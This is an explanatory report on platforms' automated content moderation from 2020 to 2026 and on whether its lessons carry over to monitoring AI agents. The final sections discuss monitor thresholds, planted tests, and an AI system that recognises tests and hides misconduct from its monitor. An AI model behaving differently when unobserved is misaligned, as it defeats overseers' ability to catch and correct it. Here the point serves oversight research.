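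The full text, published by APC (2020), asked platforms to record which removals had received no human review, whether users had tried to appeal, and which user reports had gone unanswered. It also asked them to keep the removed posts and accounts, publish figures on COVID-19-related removals, and eventually give researchers and journalists access, with privacy protections. An outside researcher could have used those records to check a sample of removals made with and without human review. In November, ADL was still asking Facebook how many of its decisions were made by AI and how many by people.

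Early in the pandemic, Marc Faddoul, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the strategy "relatively successful" in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* because platforms were largely promoting authoritative sources over disinformation. Brookings disclosed that it received money from Facebook. Faddoul's standard does not measure how well the software chose which posts to remove, because a platform can put health authorities at the top of its search results and still delete the wrong posts.

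Faddoul also expected software to keep missing context and to work less well in languages with little training data. In its August report, Facebook attributed part of the rise in hate speech removals to new automation in Burmese, but it gave no error rate for any language.

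## Automated moderation since 2021 and the case for and against a lesson about AI oversight

Reviewers returned to work in late 2020, but Facebook kept removing some posts without human review. That October an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules allowed nudity that raised awareness of breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" on the image.

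The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook had set up to review its decisions. Facebook learned of the mistake only through the Board, and it restored the post in December, too late for the campaign. It then asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that it made no difference whether software or a person had made the decision. The Board ruled against Facebook on 28 January 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023). The Board wanted users to know when software had removed a post and, in certain cases, to be able to appeal to a person.

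The Board also asked Facebook to keep checking a representative sample of its automated removals. Such checks would catch mistakes that nobody appeals, and YouTube's 2020 figures had lacked them. In a later decision, the Board noted that Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, had said it already did such checks but had published nothing to show it.

### Rules for automated decisions

In 2021, fourteen organisations, including EFF, issued a new version of the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards for content moderation first published in 2018. The group's report on the revision lists the replacement of moderators in March 2020 among the complications caused by the pandemic. Under the new version, companies should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the process, and should publish its accuracy for different languages and kinds of content. They should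 also have appeals heard by people who took no part in the original decision.

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automation alone. The requirement applies only to complaints, so software can still make the first decision by itself, and it helps only people who complain.

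In 2026, EFF concluded that its April 2020 warning had been right because automation had become "a permanent feature" of how platforms govern speech. It accepted that software can spare people from looking at horrific material but recommended using it to assist moderators rather than replace them. EFF also cited internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, on software for detecting terrorist content. The software had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". If that means 77% of the deletions that people checked were wrong, the software's precision was 23%.

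The pandemic's role in making automation permanent is less clear. YouTube brought reviewers back within months, and Facebook described automatic removal as a long-term plan in May 2020. EFF traces Facebook's use of AI against extremist posts to 2017. The lockdowns may have sped up a change the companies already wanted.

### Meta's retreat in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to automate less. It would keep searching for illegal material and the most serious violations but rely more on user reports for lesser ones. The company had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

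By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and by the time of its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction exceeded 75%. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called this increase small too, though it was between 29% and 50%. It acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes was partly responsible.

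This is roughly what a higher threshold should do, but it does not show that the software got better at telling violations from permitted posts. Meta described a fall in the *number* of mistakes, and a platform that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its precision stays the same. Removals did fall sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the quarter, its fewest since 2018, and that spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million. Meta had also loosened its hate speech rule in January, so some posts that had been violations were now allowed.

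The prevalence figures cover all of Facebook, while the figures on mistakes cover only the United States, so the harm from the change is hard to estimate. Still, prevalence barely changed in most categories. In at least some of them, Meta had probably been removing many harmless posts for little benefit.

Meta later published the accuracy figure that outsiders had wanted in 2020. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, Meta put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake. Meta preferred to stress that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts, but that share would be tiny for almost any system, because most posts are never at risk of removal.

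These measurements depend on the reviewers who label the samples. Estimated prevalence rose in several categories in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Meta had changed how it trained them. The same thing happened with nudity on Instagram in the following quarter. The estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but users had not necessarily seen more nudity.

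Meta said in the same document that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with closing gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but a change in how Meta labelled the samples could also have lowered the estimate.

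### Replacing reviewers again

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on the outside firms that employ most of its reviewers. Meta (2026) reported that its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams had, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The newer systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones had covered about 80 languages. People would still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against account closures.

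The change then happened quickly. By June, language models had replaced reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) took these figures from the Financial Times. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), drawing on the same report, added that Meta had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Some employees complained that good performance measures were lacking, which Meta denied.

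Meta's main evidence is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The figures come from tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Suppose reviewers find 800 violations and wrongly remove 100 other posts. With Meta's percentages, the software would find 880 and wrongly remove 87, which raises precision from 89% to 91%. The gain is modest but real, because the software would miss fewer violations and wrongly remove fewer posts.

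Meta gave the figures without explaining which posts it tested, in which languages, or who determined the right answers. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says only that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers also set the standard for the 13% figure, the software agreed with them more often than ordinary reviewers did. An average could also hide poor results in less common languages.

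Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's moderation software missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left up, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count could also have risen because more people knew where to report a takedown.

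Both accounts could be accurate. The software could do better than reviewers on an average post and still fail in the unusual cases that staff hear about. With fewer staff, each mistake would also last longer, whatever the error rate. Software can also repeat a single fault across many accounts at once. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

During the elections of October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition opposed to President Trump, for about 90 minutes on a national day of action. Legum (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m., about three and a half hours after the suspension. Ten days later, Meta took down an Instagram account that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, was using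 to reach Latino voters. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the account was back by the next morning.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent. The opponent's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Meta blamed technical errors and denied bias. It promised the electoral court, among other measures, that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

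Wallace presents these cases as failures of automation, and Meta largely agreed. They are weaker evidence about the new language models, because neither of Meta's explanations for the No Kings suspension involves software misreading a post. Meta first attributed the suspension to very frequent posting, then to a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and hashtags in bursts.

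The same difficulty affects some of the account closures the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her accounts over alleged fraud, and Meta refused her appeal a week later. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described the appeal as automated, which appears to conflict with Meta's assurance that people would play a key role in such decisions. But Meta said its older tools had closed all five accounts that the newspaper raised with it.

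### The case for applying the lesson to AI oversight

Software can check an AI system much as it checks a post. A developer can have a second model read what an AI agent does and score each action for signs of misconduct. The developer's system then blocks any action that scores above a chosen threshold or refers it to a person. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a 2024 talk, he said that current ways of steering AI models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation, and that he expected better moderation methods to help with AI alignment too (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*).

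The events of 2020 suggest that a developer who removes people from such a system loses their decisions and also the training examples and labels used to measure error. Facebook had to do without some prevalence estimates that spring. Similarly, a developer who saved money by letting a model approve every action could have no independent way to notice that the model had become less reliable.

People can measure error by checking a random sample. If precision is near 90%, a sample of about 3,500 removals is enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Rare failures require much larger samples. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million approved actions is harmful, people would have to check about three million at random and find no harmful ones. They could concentrate on suspicious actions instead, but would then need a way to find suspicious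 actions that the monitoring model had overlooked.

Appeals do not solve this problem. YouTube's reinstatements in 2020 gave a minimum count of wrongful removals, but creators don't appeal when their rule-breaking videos stay up, so other users have to report them. With an AI agent, the person who assigned the task might complain if the monitor blocks a harmless action. If the monitor approves a harmful one, there may be nobody who knows enough to object, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence of safety.

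Even a well-measured monitor needs a threshold, and its accuracy does not determine where that should be. Suppose the score is a reliable probability, *p*, that an action is harmful. If *M* is the cost of missing a harmful action and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should block any action that is more likely than not to be harmful. If missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any action with a probability of harm above 1%, which will stop many harmless actions. Someone has to decide the values of *M* and *F*. Douek's point that platforms choose which errors to make also applies here, and Meta revised its choice in 2025.

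### The case against

As Willner explained, the classifiers used in 2020 copied moderators' decisions without following the rules themselves. They could detect that a post resembled earlier violations but could not give a reason. When a platform changed a rule, it had to retrain its moderators and then collect thousands of new decisions from them. A language model can read the new rule, apply it at once and cite the clause it relied on. This weakens the argument that moderation software gets worse without a constant supply of human decisions, though Meta still trained its models on such decisions.

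YouTube's results are also weak evidence of how well even the software of the time could have worked. The company lost its reviewers within days and chose to remove too much, which partly explains why 50% of appeals succeeded. A developer who introduces automated checks gradually, and compares them with human decisions before relying on them, might get much better results. Meta says it is doing this. Its employees dispute how carefully, but they are complaining about a rushed introduction, and a slower one could avoid the problems they describe.

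Human review is also a weaker standard than the case for it implies. Willner thinks people are bad at this work because they cannot keep more than a few pages of rules in mind, get bored, and soon work from a rough memory of the rules. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, the contractors removed photographs of people kissing and holding hands because they understood "sexually explicit" differently from the staff who had written the rule.

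His most striking example concerns twelve full-time Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child abuse images to the American clearing house for them. According to Iyer's transcript, when they classified images separately, they agreed only about 40% of the time. What this implies about their accuracy depends on what counted as agreement. If all twelve had to give the same answer, and their errors were independent, each could have been right about 93% of the time, since 0.93 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.4. That 7% error rate is close to the rate of more than one in ten that Zuckerberg admitted for reviewers in 2018.

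People make enough mistakes that replacing them with software could reduce errors overall. They also disagree with each other, which complicates the argument about measurement, because a sample labelled by people is only as reliable as its labels. Developers could have several people judge each case, but would then need more people.

The largest difference is that moderation software checks what people do, while oversight software checks what an AI system does. Unlike a platform dealing with its users, a developer can run an AI system through the same situation thousands of times, plant opportunities for misconduct and count how many the monitor catches, or retrain the system. Planted tests can measure missed violations directly, which neither appeals nor complaints could do in 2020. In this respect, overseeing an AI system may be easier than moderating a platform.

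That advantage shrinks if the AI system can recognise a test and behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Spammers also learn to evade filters, but most people whose posts YouTube and Facebook wrongly removed in 2020 were not trying to deceive anyone. They also had a reason to appeal, whereas an AI system has no evident reason to do so when a monitor wrongly blocks it. The 2020 moderation figures therefore don't measure how well a monitor would handle a system that hides its misconduct.
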